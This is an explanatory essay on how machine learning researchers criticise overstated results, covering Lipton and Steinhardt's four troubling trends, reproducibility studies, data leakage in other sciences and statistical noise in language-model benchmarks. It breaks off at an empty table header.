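# How machine learning researchers criticise inflated results in their own field

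## What did Lipton and Steinhardt say was wrong with machine learning papers?

Machine learning researchers build programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Most of their papers report experiments, and researchers have complained for decades that their colleagues draw stronger conclusions than the results support. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, divided this complaint into four patterns and gave named examples of each. Zachary Lipton was at Carnegie Mellon University and Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, and they wrote the paper for a debates workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

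In a typical machine learning paper, researchers propose a new method and compare it with a baseline, the existing method they want to beat. They test both on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. If the new method scores higher, they report an improvement, and if it beats every earlier method, they claim the state of the art. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) followed this form closely in *Batch Normalization*. They added a step to a leading image classifier and reached the same accuracy with 14 times fewer training steps. They then combined several such networks and beat the best published result on ImageNet, a large image benchmark, with a test error of 4.8%. They wrote that this exceeded the accuracy of human raters.

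A method's score can depend on more than its quality. Researchers choose a model's hyperparameters before training starts, including the learning rate, which controls how far the model's parameters move at each step. A new method can beat a baseline only because researchers searched more carefully for its best hyperparameters, a process called tuning. The score can also change with the random seed, which fixes the random choices in a run, such as the parameters' starting values. In *Adam*, Kingma and Ba (2014) compared their training algorithm with its rivals by starting every algorithm from the same initial parameters, searching a dense grid of hyperparameters and reporting the best setting.

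An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a method to measure how much it contributes. Suppose three changes together raise a score from 80 to 84. The authors can take out the changes in turn, retraining each time. If the score is still 84 with two of them removed, the third produced the gain.

In machine learning, conferences do much of the job that journals do in other sciences, and researchers review each other's submissions. ICML had a single reviewing cycle in 2018, with a February deadline for a July meeting. That left reviewers little time to ask for new experiments and see the results.

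### Speculation presented as explanation

Batch normalisation, the step that Ioffe and Szegedy added, rescales the inputs to a network's layers. It gives the inputs a mean of zero and a variance of one over each small batch of training examples, and the network then learns a new scale and offset for them. Nobody disputes that this makes training faster. Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation was that it reduces "internal covariate shift", in which the inputs to the later layers keep changing while the early layers learn, so the later layers must keep readjusting.

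Lipton and Steinhardt objected that this explanation was treated as established. Ioffe and Szegedy stated it as technical fact from the abstract onward but never said how to measure the change in distribution, so the claim was too vague to be true or false. Other researchers then repeated it. Lipton and Steinhardt quote a 2015 paper by Hyeonwoo Noh and two colleagues, which called it "well known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to optimise.

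Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues ran the missing test in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They injected random noise after the normalising layers of networks with batch normalisation, changing the noise distribution at every step. This put back the instability that the method supposedly removes. Training barely suffered, and the noisy networks still did much better than networks without batch normalisation. The same amount of noise stopped an ordinary network from training at all. They also proposed defining internal covariate shift as the change in a layer's gradient once the layers before it have updated, and found that batch normalisation often increased it. They argue that the method instead helps by smoothing the error surface, so that a gradient stays reliable over a longer step.

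This is good evidence for the criticism, which was fairly modest. The method worked, but the explanation of why it worked was probably wrong. Lipton and Steinhardt's remedy is also modest: they ask researchers to label speculation as speculation. They praise the paper that introduced dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, because it keeps a long comparison with sexual reproduction inside a section headed "Motivation".

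### Gains without a known source

Authors often make several changes at once and report one improved score without running ablations. Readers then assume that every change was necessary. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that reviewers encourage this by rewarding technical novelty, when the gain may come from cleaning the data or tuning. Their main example is a re-test by Gábor Melis and colleagues, who traced a series of published gains in language modelling to better hyperparameter tuning.

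A simple baseline can also show that a test is easy. Lipton and Steinhardt cite Danqi Chen, Jason Bolton and Christopher Manning, who in 2016 examined a reading comprehension benchmark made from news stories. A reader could answer 73% of the questions from a single sentence, and only 2% required several sentences. The other 25% were ambiguous or contained errors about which person or thing a phrase referred to. Simpler networks and linear classifiers beat the elaborate systems researchers had tried earlier. A high score on the benchmark was therefore weak evidence that a system could read in any ordinary sense, or that its elaborate parts were useful.

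### Mathiness

Lipton and Steinhardt criticise papers for "mathiness", a term they take from the economist Paul Romer. It means mixing formal and informal statements so loosely that each makes the other seem more authoritative. Lipton recalls that early in his doctorate, an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations, because equations tend to persuade reviewers even when they are hard to decipher.

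Their chief example is the paper on Adam. Adam is an optimiser, an algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its error. It keeps a running average m of recent gradients (the slopes of the error) and a running average v of their squares. At each step it changes each parameter by −α·m/√v, where α is a step size. Two settings, β₁ and β₂, control how slowly older values lose weight in the two averages.

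Kingma and Ba supported Adam with experiments and a theorem about regret. Regret after T steps, R(T), is the algorithm's total error minus the total error that the best single fixed parameter value would have given. They stated that R(T)/T shrinks to zero for convex problems, whose error surfaces have no misleading dips. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and Kingma and Ba wrote that their analysis did not cover such cases. Lipton and Steinhardt therefore thought the theorem might be unnecessary in an applied paper.

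The proof was also wrong. In *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019, first released in 2018), Reddi, Kale and Kumar traced the mistake to an assumption that the effective step size α/√v never grows. It can grow because v gives older gradients less and less weight. Their counterexample has one parameter x between −1 and 1. The loss is Cx at every third step, with C greater than 2, and −x at the other steps. The losses over three steps add up to (C − 2)x, which is lowest at x = −1.

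Adam goes to +1, the worst point available. Suppose C = 3, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1. Once the average v has settled into its cycle, the large gradient moves x about 1.05 step sizes toward −1, because v grows at the same time and cancels most of the gradient's size. The two small gradients together move x about 1.73 step sizes toward +1.

Reddi and colleagues proposed a repaired version of Adam, AMSGrad, but Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found a fault in its convergence proof too and supplied a new one. *A Simple Convergence Proof of Adam and Adagrad* (2020) proves that Adam itself, with suitable settings, converges to a point of zero gradient on smooth non-convex problems. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, extended the counterexample to every fixed choice of β₁ and β₂. The last two results are compatible because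 Heilman and Mohanty fix the settings first and then construct a problem on which Adam fails to converge with those settings.

The paper on Adam has nearly 250,000 citations, and Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad, according to Heilman and Mohanty. Practitioners kept using the algorithm after the proof was shown to be wrong, which supports the view that the theorem was mostly decorative. This makes it harder, though not impossible, to argue that the theorem did serious harm, because Reddi and colleagues started from reports that Adam and similar methods fail to converge in some applications, such as those with very large numbers of possible outputs.

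### Misuse of language

Some technical terms imply a conclusion that nobody has argued for. Lipton and Steinhardt give the example of "dermatologist-level" classification, a phrase from *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017). Esteva and colleagues trained an image classifier on about 127,000 images and compared it with at least 21 dermatologists on images of lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. They asked the dermatologists whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion, or reassure the patient, and the classifier did better than most of them.

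Lipton and Steinhardt replied that dermatologists do a different job from the classifier. Dermatologists handle unpredictable cases in changing conditions, whereas the classifier had shown low error only on test images resembling its training data. Esteva and colleagues had restricted the comparison to images, acknowledged that doctors rely on context, and called for tests in real clinics. These caveats were sound, but the paper's title mentioned none of them.

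In a later study, a different algorithm matched dermatologists who saw only photographs but did worse than physicians who had examined the patients. Han, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of deep neural networks for the diagnosis of benign and malignant skin neoplasms*, used records from one hospital in Seoul. From photographs alone, dermatologists caught 65.8% of cancers and the algorithm caught 66.9%. In a larger comparison, with the diagnoses that 65 physicians had recorded after examining patients, the algorithm caught 62.7% and the physicians 70.2%. The physicians also gave fewer false alarms, correctly judging 95.6% of benign lesions, against 90.0% for the algorithm.

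Lipton and Steinhardt also criticised two ways researchers use words. The first is broadening terms that already have exact meanings. In statistics, "covariate shift" means that the inputs change while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, but Ioffe and Szegedy used it for any change in the inputs. The second is using "suitcase words", Marvin Minsky's name for words that pack several meanings together. "Generalisation", for example, can mean doing well on unseen examples from the same source or doing well in the outside world, and a reader who confuses the two will overrate the system.

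### Causes and remedies

Lipton and Steinhardt included their own work among the examples. Steinhardt had claimed, without an experiment to measure the effect, that high-dimensional data gives an attacker more room to construct attacks. He had also included a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" in a paper where it had little bearing on the algorithm. Lipton had named a technique "fear". They otherwise chose established researchers they admired, because junior researchers might suffer from the attention and could not respond on equal terms. They thank Ioffe, among other colleagues, for comments on the draft.

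Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that these problems have several causes. Rapid progress may have made researchers complacent, so that they excuse weak arguments when the results are strong. The field had also grown quickly since about 2012, leaving fewer experienced reviewers for each submission, and inexperienced reviewers are more likely to demand novelty or be impressed by an irrelevant theorem. Reviewers may also accept a flawed paper with strong results because rejecting it does not guarantee that anyone will fix the flaws. Journalists like comparisons with humans (a *Wired* article called one network a "simulated brain"), and Lipton had seen investors favour startups whose research had attracted press coverage.

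Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers ask themselves whether less careful work by the same authors might have won their approval. Suppose the authors present one simple idea that improves a score and report that two other ideas didn't help. If the authors had instead combined all three ideas, skipped the ablations and reported the same improvement, the paper would look richer but teach readers less. A reviewer who prefers the combined version rewards authors for leaving out experiments. Lipton and Steinhardt also suggest that authors ask themselves whether they would rely on their own explanation to make a prediction or get a system working.

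Lipton and Steinhardt also wanted conferences to make room for critical writing, though they admitted they had a conflict of interest. In 2018, the workshop *Critiquing and Correcting Trends in Machine Learning* at NeurIPS, a large conference, invited such critiques.

### How far the argument holds

Lipton and Steinhardt chose their examples rather than sampling papers or counting how many showed each pattern. They also chose not to single out junior researchers, which makes the examples even less representative. The examples can show that respected people do these things and that the errors spread, but not how common the errors are. Although the title includes the word "trends", Lipton and Steinhardt describe both the claim that the patterns are increasing and their account of the causes as speculation. They also acknowledge that standards of reproducibility had risen well above those of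 a decade earlier. The later dispute over language model benchmarks concerns several of the same patterns, which is evidence that they have persisted but not that they have become more common.

Early readers of the draft worried that cleaner papers might mean slower progress. They compared research to stochastic gradient descent, which takes quick, noisy steps based on small samples of data and tends to reach a solution sooner than a method that computes each step exactly. Lipton and Steinhardt add the example of the 2012 paper that established deep learning's reputation on ImageNet. It combined several techniques without ablations, and several later turned out to be unnecessary. But the results were so important and the experiments so expensive that it was perhaps not worth waiting for the ablations. High standards might also keep out unusual, original ideas and slow publication, as in economics,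 where a single paper can take years to publish.

They reply that most of what they ask for takes a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing. They offer the standards as heuristics, and would set them aside if an idea could not otherwise be shared. They also dispute the claim that the field's habits produced its success, since many of the papers behind deep learning were careful empirical studies.

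The reply is convincing for writing, because labelling a guess as a guess takes almost no effort. For ablations, it depends on how much compute training takes. Testing five components one at a time means five more training runs, which is easy for a small model but may not be feasible for a very large one. Lipton and Steinhardt accept that ablations can be impractical, and suggest checks that need no retraining, such as closely studying a model's errors.

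### Earlier critiques

The precedents they cite also suggest that the problem is not new. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, described artificial intelligence as a field on the border of respectability. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, one of the mistakes he attacked was the "wishful mnemonic", where a programmer gives part of a program a name that assumes it does what the programmer hopes. "Dermatologist-level" is a similar kind of label. McDermott warned that "if we can't criticize ourselves, someone else will save us the trouble", though he also expected other fields to have faults just as bad.

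Paul Cohen and Adele Howe faced a different problem in 1988, when artificial intelligence researchers mostly just described their systems and rarely published performance evaluations. Cohen and Howe asked for measurements, and for explanations of why a system works and when it will fail. By 2009 there were plenty of measurements, at least in information retrieval, the study of search engines. But Timothy Armstrong and colleagues found that researchers there kept comparing new methods with the same weak baselines, and that the gains they examined did not add up to meaningful progress. Ten new methods can each beat an old system by five points without any of them improving on the other nine.

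## Do published results hold up when other researchers repeat them?

Researchers can check a published result in three ways. They can run the authors' code and see whether it gives the same numbers. They can rebuild the method from the paper alone. Or they can test whether the method still beats its baseline when both get equally careful tuning and enough runs. A result can pass one check and fail another. For example, if the authors tuned their own method for weeks and left the baseline at its default settings, anyone who runs their code will get the published scores, but the method's advantage may disappear in a fair comparison.

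Researchers also use the same words for different checks. *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (Raff and Farris, 2022) uses "replication" for getting the same results with the authors' code, and "reproducibility" for an independent team reaching the same qualitative result. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) uses "reproducibility" for repeating an experiment with the same data and tools. Readers therefore need to know which check a "reproduction rate" refers to before they can interpret it.

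### Fair comparisons

Lipton and Steinhardt's main example of unexplained gains was a re-test that made a fair comparison of this kind. In 2017 many language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. The standard design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), dated from 1997. Researchers had recently reported better scores for two newer designs, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, a network found by an automated search through thousands of candidates.

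In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) gave all three designs the same number of parameters and tuned each one's hyperparameters with the same automatic tuner. For one LSTM this took about 1,500 trials. The table shows their results on Penn Treebank, a standard benchmark of English text. The score is perplexity, and lower is better. A perplexity of 60 means the model is about as uncertain of the next word as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words.

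| Design | Earlier published score (parameters) | Score after equal tuning (24 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million) | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 |

All three designs improved, but the LSTM improved most and went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues also retrained their best models with different random seeds, which shifted perplexity by roughly 0.4, and they judged a gap of 1.0 to be reliable. The LSTM's lead over NAS is therefore real but small. It was larger on a second benchmark, but on a third, which tests predicting single characters, the LSTM and the RHN were almost level. They concluded that the designs are closely matched and that most of the reported differences came from how researchers had trained them. They could not rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs, but they thought it more likely that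 the RHN's inventors had already tuned it heavily, leaving less room for improvement.

Results can be inflated without anyone being dishonest. In *What is a claim in ML-oriented research*, Jessica Hullman points out that researchers have a reason to keep adjusting their own model but no comparable reason to adjust the baseline, which they would like to look bad.

Reporting too few runs can mislead as badly as uneven tuning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards, and two training runs of the same algorithm can end with very different scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied a benchmark of 26 Atari games on which most papers had reported three or five runs. They ran five well-known algorithms 100 times each. They then drew small random sets of runs from each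 hundred, treated each set as a separate paper, and calculated its median score across the games, which is the usual summary.

Agarwal and colleagues found that median scores varied so much that some published figures were severe over- or underestimates. They estimated that a reliable median needs 50 to 100 runs, which is infeasible for most research projects. Even when they compared an algorithm with itself, using 100 runs on each side, a 20% difference could appear by chance.

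One ranking was wrong because it compared scores calculated in different ways. An algorithm called CURL had seemed to beat an earlier one called DER, but CURL's published result came from a protocol that picks out maximum scores, while the usual practice is to average the scores at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues applied CURL's protocol to DER, DER scored far above CURL's published result.

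Agarwal and colleagues also re-analysed published comparisons on other benchmarks. On six simulated control tasks, they found that most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones their authors claimed to have improved on, and concluded that many of the reported gains were spurious. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, several claimed improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the older algorithm on a randomly chosen game, where 50% would mean that neither algorithm was more likely to win.

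This mostly shows that there were too few published runs to tell whether the newer algorithms are worse. Rerunning the original code would not have exposed the problem, since the same code with the same seeds tends to return the same lucky score. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a range of plausible scores instead of a single number. They also suggest replacing the median with the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest, because it stabilises with far fewer runs.

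### Rebuilding a method from its paper

Edward Raff, a researcher at Booz Allen Hamilton, spent years writing machine learning software from published descriptions and kept notes. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), he used those notes to analyse 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He excluded any paper whose code he had looked at before getting his own version to work. A paper normally passed if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims with his own code. He allowed some leeway, so a claim that a method was 700 times faster still counted if he measured it as 300 times faster.

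Raff succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%. The year of publication made no detectable difference, so any reproducibility crisis in the field is decades old. The best predictor was readability, which Raff measured by how many times he had to read a paper before he could write the program. This is a subjective measure from a single reader, but he never failed with a paper that needed only one reading. He succeeded more often with papers that specified their hyperparameters and less often with those that had more equations per page. The result for equations fits Lipton and Steinhardt's complaint about mathiness.

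Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and one of the 24 whose authors didn't. Pineau and colleagues note that authors who knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to answer, so the difference doesn't show that most failures come from missing details that an email could supply.

Raff could not reproduce the other 36.5% of papers, but that does not mean their results were false. He rarely suspected that a result was false, and he recalls unclear notation, missing steps and unreported settings as the main obstacles. One successful attempt took him four and a half years, on and off, so some of his failed attempts might have succeeded with more time. He worked alone and chose papers that interested him, often for a software library he was building. Many of those described popular methods that other people had already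 rebuilt, which probably raised his success rate.

### Code and checklists at NeurIPS

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility programme in 2019 with three parts. Under a new policy, the organisers expected, but did not require, researchers to release code for accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm. Authors had to fill in a checklist about their methods and statistics, and volunteers could take part in a challenge to reproduce accepted papers.

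Pineau and colleagues' report on the programme had good data on participation. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4%. Reviewers said that code was available in 5,298 cases, that they looked at it in 2,255 of these, and that it helped their review in 1,315. About a third of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. The answers also showed a gap in the field's habits. Researchers said they clearly defined the statistics they reported in 87% of submissions, but for 36% they said error bars did not apply to their results.

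The programme's effect on the quality of the research is much less clear. Pineau and colleagues write that they have no conclusive evidence of one, and they list the accuracy of the checklist answers as an open question. Papers with code got higher review scores, but more careful authors may both write better papers and release more code.

Raff and Farris object to the emphasis on code. They argue that if other people can rerun a program but cannot rebuild the method from the paper, nobody really understands why it works. Their main example is word2vec, a 2013 method that represents words as lists of numbers. Researchers studied it using the original program or direct translations of it, and for six years nobody publicly documented that the program's steps differ from those in the paper. Raff and Farris argue that if the code had not been released, researchers trying to rebuild word2vec would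 have failed, complained, and forced its authors to correct the description. They also worry that authors leave awkward details in the code instead of explaining them in the paper, and that reviewers who see a program run will assume it does what the paper describes.

The warning about mismatches is sound, but the case for withholding code is weak. Raff and Farris call their article an opinion piece and admit that they don't know how to design a good experiment on the question. In Raff's 255 papers, releasing code had no significant relationship with success. Someone found the fault in word2vec by comparing the paper with the code, which would have been impossible if the code had been private.

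A recent audit suggests that such mismatches are common. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues drew 100 experimental papers at random from NeurIPS 2025 and had an AI system compare each paper with its code. The system could retrieve code for 87 of them and flagged 609 discrepancies in those papers. Most were missing code or differences between what the paper described and what the program did. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 10% of those wrong or trivial. Only 8% of papers had code that the system could find for every result it traced.

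### The Reproducibility Challenge

The volunteer challenge at NeurIPS 2019 was part of a series that Joelle Pineau started in 2018 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Most of the first participants were graduate students who tried to reproduce a paper as their final course project. According to Hullman, the first round covered 95 papers, and 32.7% of the reported attempts reproduced most of the work. In the NeurIPS round, participants claimed 173 papers and reviewers assessed 84 reports. Pineau and colleagues declined to turn these reports into a "reproducibility score" because they thought the findings of most such studies were too nuanced for such a coarse summary.

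The organisers have since tried to make reproductions count towards a researcher's career. In *MLRC 2026*, a NeurIPS blog post on the history of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, they acknowledge that reproductions earn little credit in a field that rewards new methods and record results. Early reports appeared in ReScience, a journal for reproductions. In 2023 the challenge moved to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a better-known journal. Sinha (2024), in *[CFP] ML Reproducibility Challenge 2025* announced the eighth edition as the first in-person conference, and it took place at Princeton University on August 21, 2025.

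In 2026 the challenge became an official track at NeurIPS, a change close to what Raff and Farris had called for four years earlier. Authors must first have their paper accepted by TMLR, and it appears in that journal's proceedings, not those of NeurIPS. The organisers accept papers that confirm earlier results as well as papers that fail to reproduce them, according to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 papers in the first track, which their authors will present in Sydney on December 10, 2026. That is a small number for a conference that already had 6,743 submissions in 2019.

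With AI agents, people can now attempt many more reproductions. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, invited people to choose papers from that year's ICML and try to reproduce them with coding agents. Abid reported in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants covered 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266, or 12%, as fully reproduced. In 23% of papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested. For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results. Many tests were smaller than the original experiments.

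Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, ran a more controlled test with 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, they fixed in advance which result an agent had to reproduce, what would count as success and how much computing time it could use. The best agent reproduced 41% of papers where code, data and a trained model had been released. That fell to 27% where the agent had to train the model itself, and to 15% where it also had to write the code. These rates partly reflect the agents' own limits, since failed attempts stopped after using an average of only 29% of their computing budget.

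### Is there a failure rate for the field?

None of these figures shows how often published results hold up across the field. In most of these projects the participants chose the papers, and their reasons for choosing could raise or lower the share that held up. A student with one term to finish will probably avoid a paper that needs a huge amount of computing. Someone else may pick a paper because they already doubt it. At the ICML event, verified claims earned a place on a leaderboard, according to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), so participants had a reason to choose papers likely to work. Nobody has measured how large these effects are.

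The definition of success matters just as much. In the ICML data, the success rate is 51% if one verified claim is enough and 12% if the whole paper has to hold up. Raff's study (63.5%) and the first challenge (32.7%) differed in people, papers, criteria and use of the authors' code, so the gap between their rates can't be traced to any one of these.

Iversen and colleagues did sample their 100 papers at random, so their finding of 8% suggests that roughly 4% to 15% of the conference's papers have code complete enough to trace every result. They audited the code and did not rerun the experiments, so a paper with incomplete code may still have correct results. Estimating how often results fail to hold up when repeated would also require a random sample, along with fixed criteria and people or agents skilled enough that a failure counts against the paper.

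### Leakage in other sciences

The best-known evidence of a "reproducibility crisis" in machine learning is mostly about other fields that use it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, examined studies that use a model's accuracy as evidence for a scientific claim, such as one about disease or war. They looked for leakage, a flaw that gives the model information it would not have in real use and so inflates its score.

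Kapoor and Narayanan describe eight types of data leakage in three groups. In the first group, researchers fail to keep the training data and the test data apart, for example by leaving copies of the same record in both. In the second, the model uses an input that gives away the answer: one model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. In the third, the test data don't match the claim, as when researchers say a model works on new patients but test it on patients who also appear in the training data.

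Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 earlier reviews from 17 fields, which together had found leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024 their list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. They call 294 a lower bound because most reviewers had read the papers but not the code. The count also can't be used to estimate how common leakage is, because they looked for reviews that reported errors.

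Kapoor and Narayanan then examined one subject themselves, the prediction of civil wars. Several political scientists had reported that complex models such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, did far better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers and narrowed them to the 12 that predicted civil war, used separate test data and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and they were the only four that claimed complex models were better.

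One of the four teams estimated missing values, such as a country's income in some year, from patterns in the rest of the data. It did this for the training and test data together, so the estimates carried the training data's links between the inputs and war into the test data, where a flexible model could use them. Two other teams reused a dataset whose missing values had been estimated in this way. The fourth used inputs that were proxies for the outcome.

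Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, the gap in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case of war than to a randomly chosen case of peace, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

According to Hullman, rerunning the code reproduced the published model rankings in all four cases before the errors were corrected, and none of the errors was visible in the text of the papers. All four results were therefore reproducible, but they did not hold up in a fair comparison. Kapoor and Narayanan could not have found the errors without the code, which is also a good argument for releasing it.

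Kapoor and Narayanan's findings don't show that machine learning researchers' own results fail at a similar rate. They treat research on machine learning methods as a separate area, and they partly blame leakage on scientists who use the tools without enough training in them. Machine learning researchers usually compare methods on shared benchmarks with a fixed split between training and test data, which removes some of the opportunities for leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that other sciences copy this practice where they can, but warn that it can lead researchers to focus on one accuracy score and neglect everything else. Shared benchmarks don't ensure fair tuning either, since the LSTM had fallen behind newer models on benchmarks of this kind.

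## How well do benchmark scores support the claims made in language model papers?

A paper about language models, the programs behind chatbots, might report that a new training method raised a model's score on a mathematics test by six points, or that a new model has the highest average score across dozens of tasks. Even when models are compared on the same test, a score can be too noisy or too coarse to support the claim a paper bases on it.

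### Noise in short tests

In early 2025 many research groups were trying to improve small "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The groups often measured progress on AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from a 2024 American school mathematics competition. A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so it can solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next.

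Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine open models 20 times each on AIME'24 and two other mathematics tests, changing only the random seed. The models had about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points across seeds. The paper calls these figures standard deviations, but its results table gives standard deviations of about 3 to 8 points on AIME'24 for the same models. The larger figures are probably the gaps between good and bad runs.

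Swings of this size are normal for such a short test. A model that solves 30% of 30 problems gets nine right, and one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The standard error, which measures how far a score is likely to be from the model's true ability, is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30), or about 8.4 points. If a paper reports a gain of 6.7 points from a single run, the new model solved two more problems than the old one, and the gain is smaller than one standard error.

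Research groups also tested their models in different ways. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, averaged its scores over 64 runs, while some other developers used one run. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses words, could change its score by up to 15 points. Running the same model on a different computer cluster could change it by up to 8 points.

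They then re-tested published models with one set of software, averaging ten runs on the AIME tests. The table shows R1-Distill, a small model that DeepSeek trained on worked solutions from its much larger model R1, and some of the models that developers made by training R1-Distill further with reinforcement learning. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across runs.

| Model | AIME'24 score (%) | AIME'25 score (%) |
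|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10–15% on AIME and two other tests. In the re-test, its three models gained between 0.2 and 2.6 points on AIME'24. The largest of these gains has a standard error of about 2.9 points, with ten runs of each model compared, so it could easily be due to chance. DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points is more than three times its standard error, and the model also improved on the following year's problems.

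Gains from fine-tuning on worked solutions from larger models held up better than gains from reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5 Instruct, a standard 7-billion-parameter model, scored 12.3% on AIME'24, while OpenThinker, a fine-tuned version of it, scored 30.5%. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that this kind of training is more mature than reinforcement learning. But the comparison favours fine-tuning, because R1-Distill, the model given reinforcement learning, had already been trained on worked solutions.

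Reinforcement learning did better on models without that preparation. The Oat-Zero method raised a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's score from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500, a 500-problem test. Its score rose from 20.7% to 28.0% on AIME'24 but only from 8.7% to 8.8% on AIME'25, which Hochlehnert and colleagues read as a sign of overfitting to the older test. Their summary that reinforcement learning methods "do not yield meaningful performance gains" is therefore too broad for their own results.

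Some researchers recommend averaging at least ten runs on small tests. This reduces the effect of luck in a model's answers, but not of luck in which problems are on the test. For R1-Distill, averaging ten runs cut the run-to-run error on AIME'24 from 4.8 points to about 1.5. A different set of 30 problems of similar difficulty would still typically shift its average by nearly 7 points, regardless of the number of runs. This matters less when comparing two models on the same test, since a hard set of problems lowers both scores.

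Rerunning a benchmark on the same trained model can't remove the effect of luck in training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained the same model three times with different seeds to see how much the results varied. It estimated that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs of each version, and that confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, and a training run usually costs far more than a test run.

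Training noise is sometimes much smaller. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports three training runs for each of several methods on difficult coding problems. The standard deviation was under 0.5 points for models with 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion, and the methods ranked in the same order in every run. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but the results are good evidence that the AIME figures don't apply to every test.

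Hochlehnert and colleagues' findings cover small open models on mathematics tests in April 2025. The standard error on a 30-problem test also shrinks as scores approach 100%, to about 4 points for a model that solves 95% of the problems. Some later papers report their results more carefully. *SD-Search* (2026) trained its method and two rivals five times each. Its method averaged 42.8% against 40.4% for one rival and beat that rival on every seed, but the paper declines to call the gap statistically significant after only five runs. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) gives averages over five seeds without the spread, which it promises to add.

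### Claims to be the best

Even a precise average can be weak evidence that one model is better than another. Suppose model A beats model B by 12 points on one task and loses by one point on each of nine others. A's average is 0.3 points higher, so its developers could claim the state of the art even though B is better on nine of the ten tasks.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, measured how often leaderboards contain results like this. YongKyung Oh, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, took the top 20 models on each of ten leaderboards (14 on two of them) and compared every pair. In each pair, the model with the better average was the winner, and it then had to pass three tests:

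- **Effect size.** Oh divides the winner's average lead by the standard deviation of its lead across tasks. The result must be above 0.2, so the average lead must be more than a fifth of the usual variation between tasks.
- **Win rate.** The winner must do better on more than 60% of the tasks.
- **Stability.** Oh removes the winner's best tasks one at a time until the ranking reverses. This must take more than 20% of the tasks.

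Model A fails all three checks. Its effect size is about 0.07, it beats B on only one of the ten tasks, and removing that task puts B ahead. A model that led by about half a point on every task would pass all three, so a small lead can be more reliable than a larger one.

Oh calls a comparison fragile if the winner fails at least one test. The table shows the failure rates for the two leaderboards that cover text-based language models, and for a forecasting benchmark that Oh scored in two ways. HELM MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and LiveBench has 21 regularly updated tasks.

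| Leaderboard | Effect size | Win rate | Stability | At least one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
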